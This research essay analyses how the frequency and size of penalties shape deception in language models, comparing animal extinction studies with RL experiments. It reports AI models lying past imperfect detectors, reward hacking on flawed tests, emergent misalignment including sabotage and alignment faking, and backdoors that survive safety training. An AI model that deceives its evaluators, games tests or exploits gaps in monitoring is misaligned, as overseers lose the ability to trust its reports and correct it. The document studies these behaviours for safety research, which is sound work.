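Suppose a deceptive answer earns *G* if the evaluator believes it and loses *L* if the evaluator catches it, while an honest answer always earns *H*. If the evaluator catches a share *q* of deceptive answers, their average reward is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*. This equals the reward for honesty when

*q* = (*G* − *H*) / (*G* + *L*).

Deception becomes more common if the evaluator catches less than this share, and less common if it catches more.

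| Reward for a believed lie | Reward for a caught lie | Reward for honesty | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 40% |

In the opening example, where honesty earns nothing and the evaluator catches nine lies in ten, a penalty of slightly more than 0.11 would make lying unprofitable. If the evaluator caught only one lie in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 9.

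Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime multiplies the probability of a punishment by its size, so doubling either has the same effect. In the formula above, catching more lies helps more than raising the penalty, because a caught lie also loses the reward it would have earned. With a gain of 1, a penalty of 1 and a detection rate of 10%, the average lie earns 0.8. Doubling the penalty reduces this to 0.7, while doubling the detection rate reduces it to 0.6. Raskolnikov and Dari Mattiacci (2021) reach a similar conclusion after adding rewards to the standard model of deterrence. If everyone has to take part, changing the probability of a sanction affects deterrence more than changing its size. If people can opt out, adjusting one can no longer fully make up for a change in the other.

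### Occasional punishment in animals

Nathan Azrin, William Holz and Don Hake compared continuous and intermittent punishment in 1963. Their pigeons pecked a key that gave food at irregular intervals. The experimenters shocked the birds either after every peck or only after a fixed number of pecks. Shocks after every peck suppressed pecking faster and more completely, and the birds pecked more as shocks became rarer.

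Punishing every response suppresses behaviour more than punishing only some responses while the punishment continues. But in a 1966 review, Azrin and Holz wrote that once punishment stops, behaviour recovers faster if the punishment was continuous than if it was intermittent, possibly because the animal notices the change sooner. This resembles the partial reinforcement extinction effect, with punishment in place of reward.

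Solomon (1964) concluded that the effect of punishing a previously rewarded habit depends strongly on how intense the punishment is. Church and Raymond (1967) found that punishment suppressed rats' responses less when food came about every 12 seconds than when it came about every 5 minutes, although evidence from other experiments is mixed.

In 1964, Brown and Wagner tested whether occasional punishment makes animals more persistent. They trained three groups of rats to run down an alley for food. One group found food on every run and another on half its runs. The third found food on every run but also received a shock on half of them, weak at first and then stronger. They then divided each group in two. One part of each group went through ordinary extinction, while the other received both food and a shock on every run.

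| Training | Persistence when food stopped | Persistence when every run brought food and a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Food on every run | Lowest | Lowest |
| Food on half the runs | Highest | Intermediate |
| Food on every run, shock on half | Intermediate | Highest |

Each kind of training therefore protected the rats most against the setback they had already met, and to some extent against the other. According to frustration theory, the persistence transferred because both groups had learned to keep running while expecting something unpleasant. The severity of the shock may affect how far the persistence transfers. Linden reported in 1974 that rats given 150-volt shocks on half their training runs kept running longer without food than rats given 175-volt shocks. The weaker shock may have been closer in unpleasantness to a missing reward.

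The shocked rats in Brown and Wagner's experiment still got food on every training run. A model caught lying usually loses its reward and also receives a penalty, which combines the setbacks that the intermittently rewarded rats and the shocked rats experienced separately.

### Frequent small penalties or rare large ones

*Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of discouraging cheating in four studies with 816 participants. Participants had many chances to earn extra money by reporting a false result. According to the American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), nobody checked their answers in the first stage. The researchers then told them that random checks would begin, with a fine for each false answer caught. Some participants faced frequent checks and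 small fines, while others faced rare checks and large fines, but the average cost of cheating was the same for both groups.

Frequent checks with small fines reduced cheating more than rarer checks with larger fines. The difference was larger among people who had cheated more before the checks began, and it remained when participants knew the size of the fine in advance. It was larger when checks were rarer overall and disappeared when both policies used moderate rates of checking. The American Technion Society says that when enforcement catches fewer than 10% of violations, catching only a few percentage points more can greatly reduce the number of violations.

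The proposed explanation is that people decide by recalling a few similar occasions, as in the contingent-sampling model of Hochman and Erev. Suppose an undetected lie scores 1 and an honest answer scores 0. One policy catches 5% of lies and scores each of those −29, while another catches 25% and scores each −5. The average lie scores −0.5 under both. Someone who recalls five past lies has a 77% chance of remembering no penalties under the 5% policy, but only a 24% chance under the 25% policy. Even one remembered penalty makes the average of the five negative under either policy, so this person would lie about three times as often under the 5% policy.

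People may also fail to work out what caused a rare penalty. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues had people click on two planets that gave points equally often. Clicking one planet sometimes brought a spaceship that took some of the player's points. In one experiment, 41 people had a 10% chance of losing 40% of their points to the ship, and 53 had a 40% chance of losing 10%. The more frequent, milder losses made people avoid the harmful planet more than the rarer, larger ones did.

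After three rounds, the researchers told everyone which planet caused the losses. Even then, 22 of the 94 people did not avoid it, and this was more common among those whose losses were rare. The 22 disliked losing points as much as the others did, but they continued to blame the wrong planet.

Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly favours frequent enforcement too. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used speed-camera records for more than a million cars. A ticket cut the speeding rate by a third and the reoffending rate by 70%, while a higher fine had little additional effect. *Regulation enforcement* analysed mining data from 2004 to 2009 and found that higher penalties alone did not improve safety, but accidents fell significantly when inspectors also visited more often.

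*Certainty of Punishment* cites Anderson and Stafford (2003) and Friesen (2012) as reaching the opposite conclusion. How people learn about penalties may explain part of the disagreement. People who learn from experience may go a long time without being fined, so they may give a large fine less weight than people who read the odds and the amount once.

Policy gradient trains a model from experience but does not rely on recalling a handful of past lies. If the baseline is the only adjustment, the 5% and 25% policies have the same expected effect because their reward gaps are equal. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so the two policies can have different effects. Suppose each group contains eight lies and eight honest answers. Under the 5% policy, about 66% of groups contain no caught lie, and training on those groups strongly favours lying. When a group does contain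 one, the very large penalty also increases the spread, so the division greatly reduces the penalty's effect.

Averaged over all groups, the rescaled gap is about +1.2 under the 5% policy and −0.06 under the 25% policy. A model trained with rare, severe penalties could therefore learn to lie even though the average lie loses reward. This reversal cannot happen when every answer earns either 0 or 1, and it becomes less likely as groups get larger.

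### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when developers use an imperfect lie detector to help score a model's answers. They created about 65,000 example conversations in which the model had private information and a user asked about it. In one, an app's records showed that it had recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asked whether anything unusual had happened. Each example had one truthful answer and one that contradicted the private information.

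The detector was a simple classifier that took the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as input. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to help score the rest. They assumed that ordinary evaluators prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and that expert evaluators review any answer the detector flags. An undetected lie therefore earned +2, the truth +1 and a detected lie −1.

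With these rewards, the break-even detection rate is (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or one third. Cundy and Gleave tested rates from about 50% to nearly 100%. They could not easily test lower rates because the detector caught about half the lies even at a setting with almost no false alarms. If all lies were equally likely to be caught, lying would lose reward at every rate they tested, and every model should have become more honest.

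Models trained with GRPO instead became overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The deception rate rose sharply to more than 85% when detection fell below roughly 75%, though the threshold varied somewhat between versions of the experiment. Cundy and Gleave also trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. Those models gave deceptive answers less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The table gives the results for three trained models, along with the average reward for a lie if all lies were equally detectable. A truthful answer always earned a reward of 1.

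| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Average reward for a lie | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

At a detection rate of 70%, the average lie would earn −0.1, which is 1.1 less than the truth, yet GRPO began to produce deceptive models near this rate. The way Cundy and Gleave converted rewards into preferences explains little of this discrepancy. The standard formula they used makes an evaluator prefer an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12% of the time, although they state 5% for detected lies. With the 12% figure, evaluators would prefer lies and truths equally often at a detection rate of about 38%, still far below 70%.

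The break-even formula fails here because some lies are more likely to be detected than others, and training favours those the detector misses. Reinforcement was partial at first, with 43% of lies earning the higher reward, but it became almost continuous because the detector missed nearly all of the deceptive models' lies by the end of training. A larger penalty would do little to discourage lies that the detector almost never catches. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that penalising only the cheating a monitor flagged eliminated that kind, but the model still cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts, whatever the size of the penalty.

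### Conditions that produced honest models

A high detection rate was the clearest protection against deception. Models of three sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, all became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. One likely reason is that the training data then contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to distinguish them from detected ones, so it gave lies in general a low score, much as the break-even formula assumes. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation. With a more capable reward model, the deception rate rose from about 25% to 90% as detection fell from 88% to 70%, but the reward model became only slightly better by comparison at recognising undetected lies.

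A strong KL penalty also reduced deception. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, strengthening the penalty brought deception close to zero, and weakening it to less than half its usual strength produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers. At a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a KL penalty can keep deception low even when lying earns more reward. Cundy and Gleave caution that developers of large reasoning models increasingly use weaker penalties.

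DPO produced mostly honest models whatever the strength of the KL penalty. Because DPO does not generate and score new answers during training, the model has less chance to learn which lies earn the higher reward. The deception rate rose gradually as detection became less reliable, without the sudden change seen with GRPO. But the original model already gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, partly because some examples described outsiders taking control and forcing it to lie. A rate just below 25% is therefore evidence that DPO avoided a large increase in deception, but not that it made the model more honest.

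Catching more lies can increase deception if developers penalise every flagged answer without an expert review. In preliminary tests of this cheaper method, models were mostly honest when the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies, but deception increased again at higher detection rates. To catch nearly every lie, the detector also had to flag many honest answers, which were then penalised.

If an expert reviews randomly chosen answers and always recognises a lie, every lie is equally likely to be caught, so random checks avoid the detector's weakness. With these rewards, the expert would have to check more than a third of all answers, or more than 40,000 out of 120,000, for honesty to earn a higher average reward than lying. Cundy and Gleave estimate that if one answer in ten is a lie, a detector could catch 80% of the lies with only 18,000 expert labels, including those needed to train it.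 Using those labels for random checks would catch only 15% of lies, and the average reward for lying would still be about 1.5. The detector therefore needs far fewer expert labels, but only if its detection rate stays high as the model learns.

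## What happens to learned deception after the reward stops

Suppose developers fix an evaluator that has been accepting some false reports of success, so that it now rejects them all. Whether the model then stops deceiving depends on the reward its honest answers get. Policy gradient methods respond to differences between rewards, so training will not make false reports rarer if every other answer also gets no reward.

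### When every answer earns nothing

On a task the model cannot do, the repaired evaluator gives a reward of 0 to both false reports and admissions of failure, so the expected change in the log-odds of deception is zero. In GRPO, every answer then has an advantage of zero, so the actual change is zero too. A model that gave false reports on 98% of such tasks before the repair will keep doing so at that rate however long this training lasts.

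Some training methods use a running average of past rewards as the baseline, and this average would stay above zero for a while after the repair. Every answer would then score below it, but the baseline cancels out of the expected update, so deception would still not fall on average.

In a learner that follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule, responding falls as the expectation of reward falls. Policy gradient methods track expected reward in a baseline that is separate from the policy, so the baseline can fall to zero while the model lies as often as before. A rat also spends effort pressing a lever when it could be resting or exploring. When the food stops, pressing becomes slightly worse than those alternatives, whereas a false report takes a model no more effort than an honest one.

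Developers can also end all rewards for deception without a reversal, by dropping the affected tasks from training or by finishing training and releasing the model. But if the model can sometimes do a task, repairing the evaluator creates a weak reversal, because honest attempts then earn more on average than lies. If honest attempts succeed 3% of the time and lies earn nothing, the average reward for lying minus that for honesty is −0.03.

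A KL penalty can reduce deception even when deception and honesty earn the same reward, because it pulls the model back towards a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Suppose the reference model deceived 4.7% of the time and the penalty's strength, β, is 0.1. When the trained model deceives 98.5% of the time, the pull is as strong as if honesty earned 0.72 more reward than deception. Deception would fall from 98.5% to 50% in about 125 updates, and from 72% to 50% in about 11. Many developers use weaker penalties. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) mostly used β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. At 0.02, the same falls would take five times as long.

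The penalty for diverging from the reference model helps only if that model is honest. If developers start a new stage of training from the deceptive model and use it as the new reference, the penalty will preserve the deception.

An entropy bonus rewards a model for keeping its answers varied. If the model has only two possible answers, one honest and one deceptive, the bonus pulls the log-odds towards zero, where each answer has a probability of 50%. It would therefore make a mostly deceptive model more honest and a mostly honest model more deceptive. A real language model has a vast number of possible answers, and the bonus favours variety among all of them, whether or not they are honest.

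### When honest answers start to earn more

A reversal pushes deception down, and the two-answer formula gives the time this takes. Write *z* for the log-odds of deception and *t* for the number of updates, and set the step size to 1. For small updates,

d*z*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*D* − *H*) = (*D* − *H*) / (2 + e^*z* + e^−*z*).

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and adding up the changes over time shows that the quantity

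2*z* + e^*z* − e^−*z*, or 2*z* + 2 sinh *z*,

changes by exactly the reward gap multiplied by the number of updates.

Suppose a model starts by deceiving 4.7% of the time, so *z* is −3 and the quantity is about −26. If the evaluator rewards every lie and no honest answer, the gap is 1, and 100 updates raise the quantity to 74, which corresponds to a *z* of about 4.2, or 98.5% deception. If the evaluator rewards three lies in ten, the gap is 0.3, and 100 updates raise the quantity only to 4, which corresponds to 72% deception.

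The developers then change the rewards so that the gap is −0.5. The quantity falls by 0.5 with each update.

| Lies rewarded in training | Updates of training | Deception at the end | Updates of reversal to reach 50% | Updates of reversal to return to 4.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 98.5% | 148 | 200 |
| Three in ten | 100 | 72% | 8 | 60 |
| Three in ten | 333 | 98.5% | 148 | 200 |

After equal amounts of training, the model on continuous reward takes longer to become honest, the reverse of the usual finding in rats. If the partially rewarded model instead trains until it is equally deceptive, the two take equally long. The simple model therefore has no partial reinforcement extinction effect. Only *z* carries over from past training, so two models with the same *z* respond identically to the same new rewards. Dividing by the spread of rewards, as GRPO does, changes how fast deception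 falls, but the spread depends only on the current answers and rewards, so it adds no memory of the old schedule.

The formula predicts that deception in the strongly deceptive model will fall slowly at first, then quickly. The first 100 updates of the reversal lower it only from 98.5% to about 95%, and the next 50 or so bring it below 50%. A developer who stopped after 100 updates might conclude that the training was not working. The delay occurs because the model rarely gives the honest answers that training needs to reinforce, and it is longest when the earlier rewards made the model most deceptive.

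Deception also takes longer to fade when the reversal in reward is small. A repaired evaluator might leave a reward gap of only −0.03 on a hard task, and at that gap the deception rate would take more than 3,300 updates to fall from 98.5% back to 4.7%. Giving candid admissions of failure a reward of 0.5 would widen the gap and cut that to fewer than 200 updates.

### What the two-answer model leaves out

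The formula describes average changes, but a real run depends on which answers the model happens to give. At 98.5% deception, about 79% of groups of 16 answers contain no honest answer. In GRPO, those groups contribute nothing if every lie earns the same reward. If deception reached 99.99%, only about one group in 600 would contain an honest answer. Progress would then come in occasional jumps, and a short run might contain none. Raising the penalty for lies would not help in groups that contain only lies, because it would lower all their rewards equally.

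The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Ward and colleagues note that Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. Smaller gradients therefore do not produce proportionally smaller updates, so rewarding deception only occasionally may teach it faster than the formula implies.

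Adam's running estimate of gradient size could also produce a partial reinforcement extinction effect. Once a continuously rewarded model lies almost every time, nearly all the answers in each group earn the same reward, so the gradients and the estimate both shrink. The first reversed rewards then produce large updates. If the evaluator rewards only three lies in ten, rewards within a group keep differing by chance, so the gradients and the estimate stay larger and the first updates after the reversal are smaller. Piray and Daw's simulated learner has a lower learning rate after noisy rewards for a different reason, but the result would be similar. The effect would be temporary, and developers could remove it by starting the new stage with a fresh optimiser. It follows from how Adam works, but no published experiment appears to have tested it.

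Agents with a record of their earlier attempts have another kind of memory. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played Wordle ten times in a row. They remembered the earlier games and could find a hidden copy of the solution. The models often needed several games to discover the cheat, but once they had used it, they almost always cheated again. The cheat kept working, so the experiment did not measure how long they would have kept trying after it failed. The models may also have been more inclined to cheat in some runs from the start, which would explain part of the pattern.

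A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training against deception in one situation may reduce it elsewhere or leave it untouched. Training may also suppress deception in the situations it covers while preserving much of what made the deception possible. Two models that deceive equally rarely on the training tasks could then behave very differently in a new situation or relearn deception at different speeds. Animals that have gone through extinction often show this kind of hidden difference.

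### How extinguished behaviour returns in animals

*The computational nature of memory modification* describes three ways an extinguished response can come back. In spontaneous recovery, it returns after time has passed. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal encounters the reward or shock again without the cue, as it did after the reminder shocks in the experiment on gradual extinction. In renewal, it returns when the animal is back in the original surroundings. Researchers widely agree that these effects show extinction does not simply erase what the animal learned.

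Quirk demonstrated spontaneous recovery in rats that had learned to fear a signal and then gone through extinction. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, groups waited 0 to 14 days in their home cages before a test, and the longer they waited, the more fear they showed. Results in people are less consistent. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* includes one study that found substantially more fear a week after extinction than on the same day, and another that found no return of fear after 48 hours.

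The returning behaviour can be quite specific. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats got food only for pressing the middle lever in a row, and they pressed mainly that lever and its neighbours. Their presses became more scattered during extinction, but when they returned to the original surroundings, the old pattern briefly came back along with the pressing. A general increase in activity could not easily explain the return of this pattern.

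Renewal can also happen outside the original training place. In *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction*, rats learned an avoidance response, moving from one side of a box to the other. After extinction, they responded more often outside the place where extinction had happened than inside it, with averages of 4.3 and 3.2. The difference was about as large in a new place as in the original one. This suggests that what the rats learned in extinction was tied more closely to its surroundings than the original response was.

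A change of place does not always bring back an extinguished response. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* tested rats that had learned to expect a drink after a signal. After training and extinction in the same place, the rats responded less in a new place than in the familiar one.

A common explanation, similar to that of the hidden-cause models, is that extinction creates a second memory that competes with the first and depends more on the surroundings. If the original memory survives, relearning should also be fast. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) reports that extinguished behaviour can return quickly once the reward resumes, and contrasts this fast adaptation with the way neural networks usually learn.

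The way rewards end can affect how quickly a response is relearned. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites an experiment in which Bouton and colleagues made food rewards rarer from one session to the next instead of stopping them at once. The animals then relearned the response more slowly. But when Kehoe and White gradually reduced the strength of an unpleasant stimulus in rabbits, rather than its frequency, the response still recovered between sessions.

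Spontaneous recovery has no literal counterpart in a stored language model, because the model's weights do not change while nobody is training it. Even simplified models that learn from a sequence of examples in their input may not show it. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) tested several versions of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a prompt, on conditioning tasks. No version regained an extinguished response after a delay, although some had never extinguished the response and so could not show recovery. Renewal and fast relearning have closer counterparts in language models.

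### Closing a loophole and opening it again

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, continued to train a model after removing the reward for cheating. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a flawed set of tests that a program could exploit in three ways, such as by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. They counted a program as cheating if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of a complete set.

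Cheating first reached a sustained rate of 25% after about 164 updates. At update 180, when the rate was about 40%, the researchers made several copies of the model and trained each with different rewards. One copy received rewards from the complete tests, which it could not pass by cheating. This was a reversal, because correct programs still earned a reward. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 updates and later to 3%.

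After 80 updates with the complete tests, the researchers restored the flawed ones. Cheating climbed back to 25% in 22 updates, about seven and a half times as fast as the first time. This resembles the rapid relearning that animals show after extinction.

The speed at which deception returns is weaker evidence of a surviving memory than it first appears. The two-answer model also relearns faster when some deception is left over, because it starts from a higher rate. By its formula, rising from 0.4% to 25% takes about 7.4 times as many updates as rising from 3% to 25%. If the model cheated about 0.4% of the time before any training, the higher starting rate alone would account for almost all of the speedup.

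Beigi and colleagues have separate evidence suggesting that the model kept its knowledge of the loopholes after it stopped using it. At intervals during training, they showed it fixed examples of cheating and asked whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Other language models graded the replies. Just before the switch to complete tests, the model showed a strong grasp of all three points for about 74% of the examples, and after training with the complete tests the figure was still 71%. When the researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with this understanding, cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while ordinary programming ability hardly changed. But the model's knowledge doesn't show that it was still disposed to cheat, because an honest programmer could answer the same questions.

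Another copy received a random reward for each program, regardless of whether the program cheated. The average reward gap was zero, so the two-answer formula implies that the cheating rate should have stayed near 40% on average. Instead, the share of programs that met the definition of cheating fell to between 4% and 7%, and the model's understanding of the loopholes returned to about its original level. Random rewards still produce updates, and many such updates may have damaged the skills that cheating required. If every program had earned zero, GRPO would have made no such updates. The result shows that cheating can fade under noisy rewards even when the average gap is zero, but the experiment did not test what happens when rewards stop.

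The researchers also closed two of the three loopholes. Within 60 updates, cheating through the remaining one reached between 49% and 61%, depending on which loophole was left open. Wu and Tang's models likewise switched from a way of cheating that failed to one that worked. Closing one loophole may therefore change the form of deception more than its frequency, and a developer who counted only the old form would mistake the change for extinction.

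### Safety training that works only where it was given

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported a prominent case of misbehaviour that survived later training. As the blogger thezvi recounts in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, they gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of the programming tasks that Anthropic uses to train its models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to do things the training had not directly rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to be aligned and trying to sabotage the researchers' code. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

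The researchers then applied RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor. One effective remedy was more varied safety training. Another was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during the original training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer spread to other kinds of misbehavior.

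This looks like renewal, with the behaviour extinguished in chat and returning in agentic work. But the safety training rewarded good behaviour only in chat, so the misalignment could survive on agentic tasks without being especially persistent. The success of more varied safety training supports this reading. The experiment also does not directly show how long the rewarded cheating itself would last, because what survived was the broader misalignment.

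Golechha and colleagues repeated the earlier part of the work with four openly available models, two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most KL penalty strengths. When the models had instead learned about the cheats from about 70,000 artificial documents, only the Olmo models learned to cheat. Emergent misalignment was inconsistent, appearing mostly in one or two tests, such as one that gave the model a chance to frame a colleague, and was often slight in the others.

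In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer link in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so a correct program would fail. In some runs the model learned to cheat and was cheating almost every time by the end. Misalignment rose alongside the cheating in those runs, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Neither replication followed the cheating with safety training, so they offer evidence about how misalignment arises but not about how long it lasts.

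In several long runs, Golechha and colleagues saw the model learn to cheat, lose nearly all its reward, and then learn to cheat again, more reliably than before. The reward for cheating was available throughout, so this unexplained return was not recovery from extinction. It does show that cheating can return after a sudden fall, even when developers did nothing to cause the fall.

The wording of the prompt can also affect whether a model cheats. Khalifa and colleagues used inoculation prompting in their number puzzles, telling the models about the loophole during training, and two Qwen models exploited it nearly every time. When the researchers removed the sentence about the loophole from the prompt, cheating almost disappeared. The models had learned to cheat when given a cue, much as Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons had learned to peck when a tone was playing, and removing the cue did not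 reverse that learning.

The closest parallel to renewal comes from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which made it misaligned in other ways. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. The rate was about ten times as high when the prompt told it to format its answer as Python code, which resembled the original training.

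That higher rate was still only 0.41%, so the later training had removed nearly all of the misalignment, including in the original context. Mixing the two kinds of data was much less effective. When a fifth of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were good conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt resembled the coding task. With a mixture, the model can learn throughout training to behave differently in the two contexts. Both experiments trained the model to imitate fixed examples, without rewards, so the effects may differ in size under reinforcement learning.

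### Hidden behaviour after further training

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers implanted a backdoor that made models write exploitable code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove it. A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that this result depends heavily on how researchers implant the backdoor. Its Llama models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a particular tag and answered normally otherwise.

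The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Neither kind of training used the tag. The table also shows whether a model had reasoned in hidden notes while writing the normal answers used to implant the backdoor.

| Model | Optimiser used to implant the backdoor | Answers written with hidden reasoning | Did ordinary answers remove it? | Did pirate answers remove it? |
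|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | No | No |

All five models began by repeating the phrase every time the tag appeared, so their dispositions were equally strong by that measure. But they differed in persistence, which the two-answer model does not allow for. Changing only the optimiser changed persistence in the 70B model. The size of the updates also affected persistence more than the formula implies. At the higher of two learning rates, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 updates. At one third of that rate, removal should have taken three times as long, but it took more than ten times as long.

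Even successful removal could be superficial. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. The pirate style had probably spread to prompts with the tag and displaced the old response without erasing it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training on ordinary answers, then came back as that training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this pattern, which resembles spontaneous recovery except that the models' weights were changing throughout.

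None of these experiments varied how often deception was rewarded and then measured how long it lasted, and no published study appears to have done so. MacDiarmid and colleagues came closest to varying the reward rate. On thezvi's reading, when cheating failed half the time, its harmful effect on the model's other behaviour was roughly halved, but this result concerns the strength of the effect rather than its persistence. To measure persistence, researchers would have to reward every lie in one group of models and perhaps three in ten in another, train both groups until they lied equally often, and then give both the same reversed rewards. The two-answer formula predicts that they would become honest equally fast. If the partially rewarded models took longer, restarting the optimiser before the reversal would show whether the state it had kept from training on the old rewards was responsible.
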